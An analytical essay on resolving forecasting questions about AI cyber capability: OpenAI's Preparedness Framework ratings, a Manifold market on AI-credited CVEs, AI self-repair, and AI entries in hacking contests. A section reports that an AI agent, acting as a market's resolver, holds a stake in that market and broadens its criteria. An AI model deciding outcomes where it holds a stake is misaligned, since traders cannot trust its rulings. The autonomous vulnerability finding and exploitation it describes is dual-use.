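OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage policies and misuse investigations. It argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects that society can't be expected to cope with a model as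 persuasive as the old High and Critical levels described.

AI Digest could have resolved the persuasion question as No, because OpenAI did not report a High rating by the deadline, but N/A was fairer. A forecaster who gave 40% was presumably predicting how persuasive models would become, and a No would have penalised them for not predicting an administrative change. Metaculus would call this an annulment, since nobody disputes the facts.

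In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues at AI Digest wrote that they would have to resolve the CBRN question as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked the category differently. The final table instead lists the answer as Yes, and Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, seems to have met the bar. The change is defensible because the old and new definitions of High overlap heavily. The old one included helping anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat, and the new one covers helping novices to create known biological or chemical threats, so a model that meets the new definition would normally meet the old one.

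### If the Medium rating had come two months later

If OpenAI had published the Deep Research results on April 25 instead of February 25, the report would probably have resembled OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework. That card reports that neither model reaches High in any tracked category. Under the old rules, the two models might have been rated anything up to Medium.

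AI Digest could have tried to infer the old rating from the test scores. o3 solved 58% of the professional challenges, and Deep Research had passed the Medium threshold with 47%, so o3 would probably have been rated Medium too. But the question asked what OpenAI reported, so an inference by AI Digest would not have counted. AI Digest also could not have matched the old level to a new one, as it did for CBRN, because the new framework had nothing equivalent to Medium.

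The question could otherwise have resolved Yes only through the words "or higher", which a High rating on cybersecurity before the end of 2025 would have satisfied. OpenAI gave no model that rating in time. The first launch it treated as High on cybersecurity came five weeks after the deadline, accompanied by the "GPT-5.3-Codex System Card" (February 2026).

The question would therefore have resolved as N/A or No, even though the model's abilities would have been the same. N/A seems likelier, since AI Digest initially planned to cancel both questions that the revision had disrupted. The 60% forecast was in effect a forecast that a model would reach Medium and that OpenAI would still be using that label when it did, though few respondents are likely to have thought about the second condition.

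### Two records that disagree

Binksmith and colleagues write that o1-preview, the survey's baseline model, was rated Medium on cybersecurity and Low on CBRN. If that were true, the cybersecurity question would have been settled before it opened.

This is almost certainly a mistake that swaps the cybersecurity and CBRN ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reproduces OpenAI's scorecard for the o1 models, which shows Low for cybersecurity and Medium for CBRN. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an outside critique of the tests on o1-preview, also reports that OpenAI raised that model's CBRN rating from Low to Medium. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* still rates cybersecurity Low, and the Deep Research card describes that model's Medium rating as the first for cybersecurity.

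The survey's thresholds also make sense only with the ratings this way round, because each question asked about the next level up. The error probably had little effect on the forecasts. Respondents would have answered close to 100% if they had believed that a model was already rated Medium, but the median was 60%.

The other discrepancy is between two copies of the question on Metaculus. The one in the survey's own Community, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, resolved Yes. In June 2026, the copy in the Community of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team still showed a 90% chance and no resolution, although the answer had been public for sixteen months. The volunteer curator probably never went back to resolve it. The 90% is no longer a forecast about AI, and may reflect old predictions that people never updated or doubt about whether the curator would ever act.

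The CBRN question has a worse version of the same problem. According to Metaculus, it opened on December 4, 2024 and was due to resolve on January 1, 2026. Nine forecasters there gave it 40% in July 2025. A year later, the Metaculus copy was still unresolved, at 10%, while AI Digest had recorded Yes. Anyone who looked up the question on Metaculus would have thought that OpenAI had probably not reported a High rating.

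### High as a precaution

OpenAI's more recent designations raise a problem that the 2024 question avoided. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on cybersecurity as a precaution. In August 2026, Reuters reported in "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra" that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship. On September 1, in "Path to Astra", OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level.

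If a question asks whether OpenAI has reported a model "as having" a given level, the September designation clearly counts and "cannot rule out" clearly does not, because the model could still be below the threshold.

GPT-5.3-Codex is the hard case. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, which amounts to admitting that it hadn't established that the model meets the definition. But the designation may have much the same practical effect as a confirmed rating. The 2025 framework defines High by what a model can do, but it also requires safeguards at that level, and treating a model as High presumably means applying them. The framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group use "holistic judgment" instead of relying on test scores alone, and any test result counts as a lower bound on what a model can do. Under those rules, there is little difference between "is High" and "we are treating it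 as High."

On the wording alone, No is the better answer, because "having" a level is a claim about the model. But the CBRN outcome suggests that AI Digest might well have said Yes, since Epoch AI explains that outcome only by saying that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". The 2023 scorecard would have made the choice easier, because it required one of four levels in each category and would have listed a precautionary High simply as High.

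A 2024 forecast about a "Critical" model used a different threshold from the one OpenAI adopted in 2025. In the 2023 framework, one way for a model to reach Critical was to find and exploit zero-days of every severity across all software projects. The 2025 version says "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is a lower bar. OpenAI also expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, and required a halt to development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, noted that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical models. OpenAI began rolling Astra out two days after the designation, so by then it had presumably specified the safeguards or changed the rule.

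### OpenAI as a judge of its own models

A developer's rating is a convenient source for resolving questions because it appears in a dated public document, usually when a model launches, and a resolver can check it in minutes. OpenAI can also test versions without safeguards, which outsiders normally can't. An independent tester with only the released product may end up measuring how often it refuses rather than its hacking ability.

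A company has a motive to rate its own models too low. Many respondents expected OpenAI to do this, though Epoch AI thinks they overestimated the incentive. The incentive also depends on the level. The Medium threshold gave OpenAI little reason to underrate a model, since it could release a Medium model anyway. High is a better test of the company's honesty because it requires strong safeguards before release, and OpenAI applied that rating before it had firm proof. This is some evidence against systematic underrating, but one company's behaviour over a year or two is weak evidence of what it will do when a rating would delay an important launch.

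Outside checks on OpenAI's ratings are weak. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that qualified independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations, on a schedule set by the Safety Advisory Group or at the request of OpenAI's leadership or board. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation if OpenAI decides that a launch warrants it, and "when available and feasible". It can also be unclear which model was tested. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* argues that the card for the full o1 model largely reported tests of something else. Its author asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model but got no substantive reply.

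The bigger weakness for forecasting is that OpenAI controls the rating scale as well as the rating. A question is still answerable if OpenAI underrates a model, but it can become unanswerable if OpenAI removes a level or a category. OpenAI did both in one day, for reasons unrelated to forecasting. A self-rating is a sound source for a question about what a company will say, provided that the question specifies the version of the scale. As evidence of how well a model can hack, the rating needs to be read alongside the test scores. In the Deep Research card, those scores are more informative than the "Medium" rating, and they show how much of the model's apparent skill came from looking up the answers.

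## An AI agent credited with a numbered vulnerability

OpenAI's ratings were hard to forecast because OpenAI could change the scale. The CVE catalogue looks like a steadier source, since no AI company controls its format and every entry has a number and a date. Traders on a Manifold market are betting on whether an AI agent will "autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability (assigned CVE)" by the end of 2026. By June 2026, companies had claimed CVE numbers for well over a hundred flaws that they say their AI systems found, yet the market was still open, at 90%. Most of the difficulty in resolving the question comes from deciding what counts as "credited".

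### What the criteria require

The market resolves Yes if, before January 1, 2027, a CVE report credits an AI agent with having autonomously discovered a novel vulnerability. Below that sentence the creator lists four requirements:

- The flaw has a CVE number.
- The AI discovered it through its own analysis and did more than assist a human.
- The flaw is in a real, deployed system, not in a hacking contest or an application that is vulnerable on purpose.
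- An AI-enhanced fuzzer counts if it does "novel reasoning about attack surfaces".

A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of malformed inputs to software until it crashes. An attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can send input. The market's rules exclude automated scanners without AI reasoning, AI coding assistants, and tools that look for known patterns.

Some of these boundaries are hard to apply. The creator mentions Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen, in which a language model writes the targets that a fuzzer then tests. The model helps decide where to look, but the fuzzer produces the crash, so a resolver would have to judge whether choosing where to look counts as novel reasoning. The exclusion of coding assistants is also awkward because it depends on the type of product, and security researchers hunt for flaws with Claude, which many programmers use as a coding assistant.

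The title also requires the agent to "report" the flaw, but the requirements don't mention reporting. This could matter because people usually do the reporting. On a dashboard of flaws its models have found, Anthropic (2026) describes hiring six outside security firms to reproduce findings and write reports for the software's maintainers. It sends other findings directly to maintainers without that independent check. A resolver who took the title literally might reject most of these flaws.

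### The ruling of February 14, 2026

The market's creator is Terminator2, an account that Manifold marks with a robot symbol. In the description it put the chance of Yes at about 55%, then bought 15 mana of Yes at 49%. It argued in a comment that getting a CVE to treat the AI as the discoverer, instead of as the human researcher's tool, was harder than finding bugs, and that this difficulty was the main thing keeping the price below 50%. It called the market a question about "attribution norms more than capability", and expected researchers to credit their agents because that "makes for a better paper".

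A trader then asked whether it would be enough for the human named in the official report to state clearly, in a blog or social media post, that the agent had made the discovery.

The creator ruled on February 14 that the market would resolve Yes if an AI agent demonstrably did the core discovery work, even if a human filed the CVE report. A blog post or paper documenting the agent's role would be enough evidence. The ruling doesn't mention social media posts. Traders are relying on the market page's AI-written summary of the creator's comment, which was itself written by a language model.

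The ruling contradicts the opening sentence of the criteria, which requires the credit to be in the CVE report. But it is consistent with the list of requirements, which includes a CVE number but not credit. Someone who bought No because CVE reports rarely credit an AI had a good argument under the original text, and the creator had publicly made the same argument. The creator held Yes shares when the ruling overrode that argument.

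There is also a reasonable case for the ruling. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, points out that CVE credits are not standardised and that their wording depends on the organisation that fills in the record. Under the original text, the same discovery could therefore resolve the market Yes or No depending on which organisation filled in the record. The February version is closer to what most readers of the title would want to know. The creator could instead have left the first market alone and opened a second one with the broader rule.

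The price had reached 90% by April 19. The ruling probably contributed, but it was not the only influence. One trader spent 213 mana on Yes, almost a quarter of the market's total volume of 920 mana, and another linked to a talk about a Linux kernel flaw that an AI had found. The newest copy of the listing dates from June 10, 2026, and is on Accrue's *(AGENT) Claudius Maximus*, a page that collects this creator's markets. The price, number of traders and volume were unchanged, so apparently nobody had traded for seven weeks.

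### A resolver that also trades

Terminator2 describes itself as an autonomous AI agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and trades on Manifold. A person who goes by marbinner built it and provides "infrastructure and occasional direction". Some of the strongest candidates for a Yes are flaws that Anthropic's models found, so Terminator2, as the resolver, has to judge claims by the company whose model it runs on. Nothing suggests that this affected the ruling.

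The creator's financial interest was also tiny. Fifteen mana at 49% buys about 30 shares, for a profit of roughly 15 mana if the bet wins. That is too little to explain the ruling, but traders can't tell whether a clarification is self-interested, and Manifold's rules would permit the same conduct with a much larger stake. Its moderators leave defensible resolutions in place, and both Yes and No are defensible here, so in practice the creator's reading is final.

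Terminator2 publishes lessons from its losses, and some of them apply to its own market. It once put 960 mana into ten answers on a single market before noticing that all ten depended on one creator's judgement, and it now limits itself to 300 mana per market. It also reports that AI-generated articles repeatedly fooled its research agents into believing that a company had released a new model, so it now checks the company's own announcement. That check works for a product launch, but not for a question about how much of a discovery an AI made, because the company's announcement is then the claim in dispute.

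The same account, Terminator2, ran a market on whether an AI agent would earn more than 10% on a portfolio of prediction-market bets by the end of 2026. It disclosed that it was one such agent and had "skin in the game", though other agents could also trigger a Yes. Accrue lists the market as resolved by June, with a price of 94%. The resolution was probably Yes, since the deadline was still more than six months away.

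Other creators set stricter rules for themselves. In Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026*, the creator promises not to trade and rules out AI-written clarifications. The criteria also require proof by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that each condition must be more likely true than not. The phrase "demonstrably did the core discovery work" is much vaguer because it doesn't specify who must be convinced.

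### Who gets the credit

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws, found two in the database engine SQLite that test the criteria. Google announced the earlier one in November 2024 as Big Sleep's first real-world vulnerability. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers had failed to find it by fuzzing. But SQLite's developers had not yet released the affected version, so no users were at risk and the flaw would fail the "real deployed system" requirement. SecurityWeek gives a CVE number for the later flaw but not for this one.

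In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had discovered the later find, CVE-2025-6965 (The Record, *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*; The Hacker News, 2025). The CVE Program's entry, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), lists the finder as "Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, with assistance from Google Big Sleep". This wording nearly matches the market's exclusion of an AI that "just assisted a human", so the credit points to No. Google assigned the CVE number itself, so both accounts come from the same company. The entry's field for how the flaw was discovered is marked "UNKNOWN".

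The official credit may be the more accurate one. Google described the flaw as "only known to threat actors", so it must have had some sign that attackers knew about it, and its human analysts may have supplied the lead. It is also unclear whether the flaw counts as "novel", since it was a zero-day but someone else had found it first.

Anthropic's flaws are a larger sample. In April 2026 VulnCheck searched the CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records, 40 of which credited the company's researchers or their partners. The other 35 were flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products connected to them. Sorted by wording, the credits on the 40 are:

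- 29 credit people "using Claude". Of these, 28 are flaws in the Firefox browser, each credited to the same seven people.
- 9 credit the security firm Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research".
- 2 name only people.

None of the 40 CVE records credits an AI with discovering a flaw by itself. Two name only people, including the record for CVE-2026-5194, a critical flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let attackers forge security certificates. It credits "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic", although Anthropic lists the flaw among those its models found.

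The best candidate for a Yes is CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker run code remotely without logging in. The credit reads "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", which does not meet the question's original wording. But VulnCheck reports that Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview identified and exploited the flaw fully autonomously, which should be enough for a Yes under the February ruling.

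Other well-known finds were reported without a CVE number to check. VulnCheck noted in April that three of the discoveries Anthropic publicised most had none at that point: a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg and a set of Linux kernel attacks. Shostack + Associates' *Vulnerability Finding* quotes a February Axios report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws "with little to no prompting", but that count doesn't identify any CVE. NYU Tandon also gives no CVE numbers for the zero-days in the test it describes.

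OpenAI's models found nine zero-days in JFrog's Artifactory platform, according to the OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns*. The OECD's AI-generated summary gives no CVE numbers or credits. A resolver would need the CVE numbers and some account of what the models did before counting these flaws.

AISLE, a company that sells AI-driven security, makes the clearest claim of autonomy. Its *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), published on January 27, describes a system that scans, analyses, writes patches and checks them. According to AISLE, people choose the targets and oversee the system but "don't perform the vulnerability discovery". AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026) says the system also submitted reports to HackerOne under the pseudonym "Giant Anteater" and earned five CVEs in curl, a widely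 used tool for transferring data. The curl case comes closest to the title's "discover and report", although AISLE is describing its own product. One of AISLE's official credits, in an OpenSSL record from April 2026, names two AISLE employees and one Anthropic employee but no AI.

The table applies both versions of the market's text to these cases.

| Find | CVE number | Credit | Original wording | February ruling |
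|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, SQLite, 2024 | none given | none given | No | No, unreleased version |
| Big Sleep, SQLite, 2025 | CVE-2025-6965 | Google employee, "with assistance from" Big Sleep | No | Arguable |
| AISLE's system, curl, 2025 | five | not stated by AISLE | Unclear | Probably Yes |
| Claude, Firefox, 2026 | 28 | seven people "using Claude" | No | Arguable |
| Claude, wolfSSL certificates, 2026 | CVE-2026-5194 | one person, no AI | No | Arguable |
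| Claude Mythos Preview, FreeBSD, 2026 | CVE-2026-4747 | one person "using Claude" | No | Yes |
| OpenAI models, Artifactory | none given | none given | No | No, unless CVEs exist |

Whether the "arguable" cases count depends on how much the humans did, which a credit such as "using Claude" doesn't show. Seven people might have steered the model through each step, or they might have started it and read the results. The more sensible reading, which the February ruling supports, is that a human may choose the target as long as the AI finds the flaw. No known find would count if giving the model a target disqualified it. Even Mythos Preview finds zero-days "when directed by a user to do so", as Anthropic writes.

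### Whether the finds are new and the evidence stable

A vulnerability with a CVE number and a documented AI role in its discovery might still not be "novel". Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the firm Rival Security traced one of Mythos's celebrated discoveries to a CVE already in the model's training data. Recognising a flaw from training data is still useful, but it isn't a new discovery.

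Other researchers can also report a flaw first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviewed the public ledger of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with its models, and counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The model may have found those flaws independently, and even before anyone else, but the market doesn't specify whether a flaw must be new when the AI finds it or when somebody reports it.

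Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells competing information about flaws, but his counts are easy to check. When he looked in September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202. The ledger listed 82 CVEs, but a separate CVE list had only 70. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings. None of this makes the FreeBSD flaw doubtful, but a resolver should rely on individual records rather than totals.

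The sources also change over time. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, even though it was the only CVE that VulnCheck could tie explicitly to Glasswing. The ledger included it by November 2. A resolver who relied on the ledger alone would therefore have missed the best case for Yes in June but not in November.

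It may soon become easier for an AI agent to appear in the credit field. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers and write the records. According to Callahan (2026), Anthropic became one in July 2026, with authority over software that it develops, maintains or distributes. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes also giving AI companies a role as researchers, because they may find flaws faster than the existing process can handle. A company with that role could presumably credit its own model with finding a flaw in someone else's software. That would meet the original wording, but the credit would be no more independent than a blog post. Google could already write the credit itself in 2025, and it listed its employee first.

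### No start date

The criteria set a deadline but no start date. Read literally, they count a CVE from any year before 2027, even one from before the market opened.

This matters little under the original wording, because none of the older credits above clearly names an AI as an autonomous discoverer. Under the February ruling, though, the market could have resolved Yes on the day the ruling was made if the creator had accepted AISLE's description of its system. That description was already public on February 14, and AISLE's curl CVEs dated from 2025. Big Sleep's 2025 flaw was also available by then but was a weaker candidate.

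The creator may have assumed, without writing it down, that only finds made after the market opened would count. Metaculus had to resolve its question about Facebook's news feed as Ambiguous because of a similar oversight. Even if that start date had applied, this market would not have stayed open for long, because the CVE Program published the FreeBSD flaw on March 26, 2026. *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* avoids the problem because its first condition is that the incident "occurs in 2026".

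The 90% price is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an AI would find a flaw in the remaining months, since several had already found one. A trader who was sure of Yes in June would have earned 11% by buying at 90 cents and waiting until the end of the year, a modest return for locking up mana in a market where one account decides the outcome. Much of the remaining 10% probably reflects doubts about when, and whether, the creator would accept the evidence.

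### A model that fixes its own code

The CVE market became more lenient, but the Manifold market on GPT-5.3-Codex has criteria that almost nothing could satisfy. The question is whether the model or a direct successor will "independently" fix a critical vulnerability in its own code by July 1, 2026. The model must detect the flaw without outside reports or human notification, fix it without human direction, and validate the fix without human verification. Only official statements from OpenAI or "credible technical documentation" count as evidence.

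It isn't clear what counts as the model's "own code". A language model consists mostly of numerical weights, which don't have the kind of bugs programmers patch. The criteria widen the phrase to "its own codebase or training infrastructure", which could cover the software that trains and runs the model, and perhaps the Codex product built around it. OpenAI says that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug its own training and manage its deployment, but the market's criteria distinguish such assistance from an independent fix.

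Outsiders could not have verified a Yes, because they can't see OpenAI's training systems or internal logs. OpenAI could have done so in principle, but the ban on human verification makes this difficult. Before announcing that a model had fixed a critical flaw, the company would surely have its engineers check that the flaw was real and the fix worked. If that check counts as human verification, no announced fix would qualify. A more generous resolver could accept a fix that the model had tested and deployed before anyone looked, with engineers confirming it afterwards from the logs. OpenAI would then have to disclose that a model had changed critical software without review, and it has little reason to do so.

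The text sets a severity threshold but doesn't specify who assigns the score. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and a software maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. These figures concern a different company's model, but they are a reason to distrust a severity score assigned by the model that found the flaw.

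The market resolves No if no evidence emerges by the deadline. This rule makes it easy to settle, but a No would show only that nobody published such a claim. The newest copy dates from February 23, when the price was 10%, so the recorded outcome is unknown. The criteria require No unless OpenAI or someone with access to its systems documented such a fix.

An AI wrote the market's description, according to a note at the bottom. The description gives the argument that human teams would probably catch any flaw first, which is a sensible reason for a low price. It leaves out how anyone would prove that no human team had found the flaw first.

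### Other questions about AI-found flaws

These platforms appear to have resolved no question that asked directly whether an AI would find a zero-day. The closest Metaculus question, about the data of 100 million Americans, concerned the use of a zero-day, not its discovery. Google's threat analysts say criminals have since used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, but questions about attacks have other wording problems.

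The resolved markets closest to the subject are about the number of CVE records. Manifold's *How many Code Vulnerabilities (Published CVE Records) will there be in 2025* resolved on January 30, 2026, using the official count on CVE.org. Its creator, Mr Beastly, linked it to AI by reminding traders that coding agents were expected to reach "PhD+ level" that year. Ten people traded 9,100 mana.

The source was excellent, but the answer labels were confusing. The market listed percentages with numbers in brackets, and the apparent winner was "50% (<20,038)". The labels implied that there were about 40,077 new records in 2024, so this answer could mean either that the 2025 total was less than half of that or that the number had risen by less than half. The description uses the word "increase", which supports the second reading. But the next answer, "100%", covered a range starting at "same at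 2024", which makes sense only as a total. With 45,000 records in 2025, a trader could have defended either answer. The final prices were 71% for "50%" and 22% for "100%", so some of the money probably went on the wrong interpretation.

Mr Beastly also asked simpler questions about whether the number of CVE records would more than double. Accrue's *Mr Beastly* lists the 2025 market as resolved, at 1%, and the 2026 market as open at 35% in June, with 24 traders. The higher probability for 2026 is understandable, because Epoch AI found that after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs rose to more than 3.5 times the previous monthly peak. That doesn't settle the market, which requires the total across all severities to more than double over a full year.

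Counting records avoids disputes over credit, but it doesn't show how many flaws AI found, and the count lags well behind what the models find. By November 2, Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 vulnerabilities and counted 230 CVE records for them, fewer than one in twenty. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some of them fix flaws without publishing one. Human review also slows the process, since outside firms had examined only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws the models had produced.

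Accrue lists an open Manifold question, at 33%, on whether an AI will find an "infinite mana exploit" in Manifold by the end of 2027. This would be easier to check because the platform itself is the target, so Manifold's staff could see an account fill up with mana it had not earned. They would still have to work out whether an AI found the exploit or a person found it with an AI's help.

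## An AI winning a hacking contest

Metaculus and Manifold appear to have no question on an AI winning or placing in a capture-the-flag hacking contest, including the famous one at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. They also appear to have none on the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year competition for automated security systems that DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in August 2025. Such questions should be easier to resolve than ones about who discovered a flaw, because a contest ends with a public scoreboard.

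The most similar questions are about programming contests, where entrants write code to solve puzzles within a time limit. The people who wrote these questions had to settle many of the same points.

### Programming contests as a substitute

The Metaculus question *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) was about a website that runs frequent programming contests. The forecast was about 1%, and the question resolved No on January 5, 2025. It drew 489 forecasters, nearly six times as many as the Metaculus question on a $1 billion AI disaster, probably because it was part of Astral Codex Ten's 2024 prediction contest.

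The question was presumably easy to resolve as No, but a Yes could have been harder to decide because the title alone doesn't make clear whether an unofficial entry or a win in one of the site's easier contests would count.

A dispute over whether an AI had won would also have affected a second question. In Metaculus' *AI Wins Coding Competition in 2024?*, 18 people forecast a development in open-source AI twice, once assuming an AI would win and once assuming none would. They gave 20% both times. Since no AI won, Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed a win and resolved the other one Yes.

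Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* has more detailed rules. The IOI, or International Olympiad in Informatics, is a yearly programming contest for high school students, and about the top 30 win gold. The market resolves Yes if an AI earns the equivalent of gold before 2027. In April 2025 it stood at 86%, with 87 traders. The rules include these conditions:

- The AI has the same time as a human contestant, but can use any amount of computing power in that time.
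- It follows the same submission rules and can't use the internet.
- It must not have had access to the problems beforehand, including in its training data.
- It must compete on the most recent olympiad's problems.

A question that asks for the "equivalent" of gold doesn't require the organisers to admit an AI as a contestant, but someone else then has to judge whether the AI worked under the same conditions as the students.

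The creator originally required the AI to be published before the olympiad, which let outsiders easily rule out training on the problems. The creator later dropped that rule and required only that the AI use no training data from the contest. If the model is unreleased, the resolver has to rely on the developer's word that it met this requirement.

The change made Yes more likely, because a company could now qualify with an unreleased model. A label beside the creator's comment indicates a bet on Yes, so the conflict of interest resembles the one in the CVE market. But this creator offered to compensate anyone who had traded before the change and wanted to reverse the trade.

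The market also resolves Yes if a Metaculus question on the same milestone resolves to a date before the deadline. If the two questions' rules differ, traders have to guess which the creator would follow.

Other Manifold creators used ratings instead of a single win, which reduces the role of luck. *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* allows a median over an AI's last five Codeforces contests. It also requires full automation and caps computing costs at $80 per contest, so that a company can't win by running the equivalent of a large team.

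Manifold's question *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* was at 25% in July 2025. It required an AI company to announce and verify a rating above 3985, the best human rating at the end of 2024. The company would therefore have been verifying its own model's rating.

### Which contest, and which round

In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions, with very different results:

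| Competition | Month | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| College cyber defence, western US qualifier | February | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, aimed at high school students | March | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box, AI vs Human CTF | March | 30th of 161 |
| College cyber defence, western US regional | March | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | April | solved nothing |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | April | solved nothing |
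| Airbnb's event for technology companies | June | 39th of about 180 |

Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges at the Hack The Box event and, less than three weeks later, none at PlaidCTF. PlaidCTF was much harder, and about 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing. A question on whether an AI would finish in the top fifth of "a CTF" would have resolved Yes on the Hack The Box result, while the same question about PlaidCTF would have resolved No.

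When the resolver reads the scoreboard also matters. At the Airbnb event, Claude was in 4th place after an hour, then solved only two more challenges in two days. At the Hack The Box event, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher running it was moving apartments. Anthropic calculated that if Claude had started on time, it would have come 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams instead of fourth. A question on the best AI team would still have had to resolve on the actual result.

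Percentage rankings need a fixed denominator. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that 403 teams registered for the same Hack The Box event, which the company ran with Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Only 158 of them solved any challenges. The best agent, CAI, came 20th, which is in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge.

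CAI later placed 859th in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger Hack The Box contest, solving 20 of 62 challenges. That put it in roughly the top tenth of registered teams, or the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* notes that many of the challenges required connecting to outside machines, while most of the agents worked only locally. Its headline is true of most human teams, but no AI won either contest.

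"An AI wins at DEF CON" would be especially bad wording because the conference hosts many contests. The main capture-the-flag (CTF) contest has an online qualifier and a final in Las Vegas. The 2026 qualifier mostly used the Jeopardy format, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). In this format, teams earn points by solving separate challenges. CTFtime, a site that tracks CTF results, lists the 2025 final as attack-defence, in which teams break into each other's systems while protecting their own.

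Even a team's name can mislead, because the same team may enter more than one contest. Shellphish, a group founded at UC Santa Barbara, came 11th of 12 in the main DEF CON final in August 2025. DARPA (2025) also listed it among the seven finalists in AIxCC, which it entered with an automated system. DARPA announced the AIxCC results at the same conference.

A numerical threshold would not carry over well from year to year either. Maple Mallard Magistrates won the 2025 final with 976,068 points, then designed the 2026 challenges under another name. Blue Water won in 2026 with 578,103 points, according to Georgia Tech, which had several students on the team. Because the game was different, the lower score doesn't show that the teams became weaker.

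### Guests on the scoreboard

Organisers have let AI systems play without making them ordinary contestants. At the finals of Codegate 2026, a large hacking contest in Seoul, an "AI Hacker" took part as a special guest, according to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026). A Korean university and the contest's organisation jointly developed it. BunkyoWesterns, a Japanese team, won the open division and 50 million won (about $36,000).

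The AI placed 18th in that division, according to a Korean news report, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). If it had scored highest, a resolver would have had to choose between the scoreboard and the official prize. A question can avoid this by stating which one counts.

Guests may also compete under different conditions. In the 2026 college cyber defence final, Anthropic's AI agents defended a network alongside ten student teams. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the agents came seventh of 11, with little help from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used up to 32 agents, while each student team had eight members. Two of the hired attackers targeted the AI team, and the others attacked the students.

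The 2025 rounds had similar differences. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the students. In the regional, the students had to protect physical devices such as security cameras, but Claude did not. People could therefore have disputed whether each of these events met a rule requiring "equivalent conditions."

### Contests that only a machine can win

Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm whose system came second in AIxCC, writes that the rules prohibited human interaction. All seven finalists were automated systems, so an automated system was certain to win. The $4 million prize went to Team Atlanta, a group of engineers from universities and Samsung, for its system, Atlantis.

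A question on whether an AI would win a hacking contest at DEF CON in 2025 could have resolved Yes for this reason alone. DARPA had held such a contest before, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which a system called Mayhem beat six other machines without using a language model. So 2016, six years before ChatGPT, is a defensible answer to "When will an AI first win a hacking contest?" DEF CON 2026 had another such contest, AI Village's *HalCTF*, in which autonomous agents competed for flags.

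A question about performance would have suited AIxCC better than one about winning. DARPA planted 63 flaws in real open-source software for the final, and according to Shapira, the finalists together found 54 and patched 43. They found 37% and patched 25% at the semifinal a year earlier, which would have given forecasters a baseline.

DARPA describes the final's patching rate as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 patched flaws were 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 that the systems identified. A question that copied DARPA's phrase could have resolved to either percentage.

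### Human teams that use agents

In August 2026, the car security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) announced that its team had won the Car Hacking Village contest at DEF CON, ahead of more than 80 other teams. Its researchers ran several AI agents at once to look for flaws, then reviewed the findings and decided what to do next. Most people would call this a human win with good tools. A question about "an AI system" winning should say that a win like this counts as human, because a trader holding Yes would gain from arguing that the AI won.

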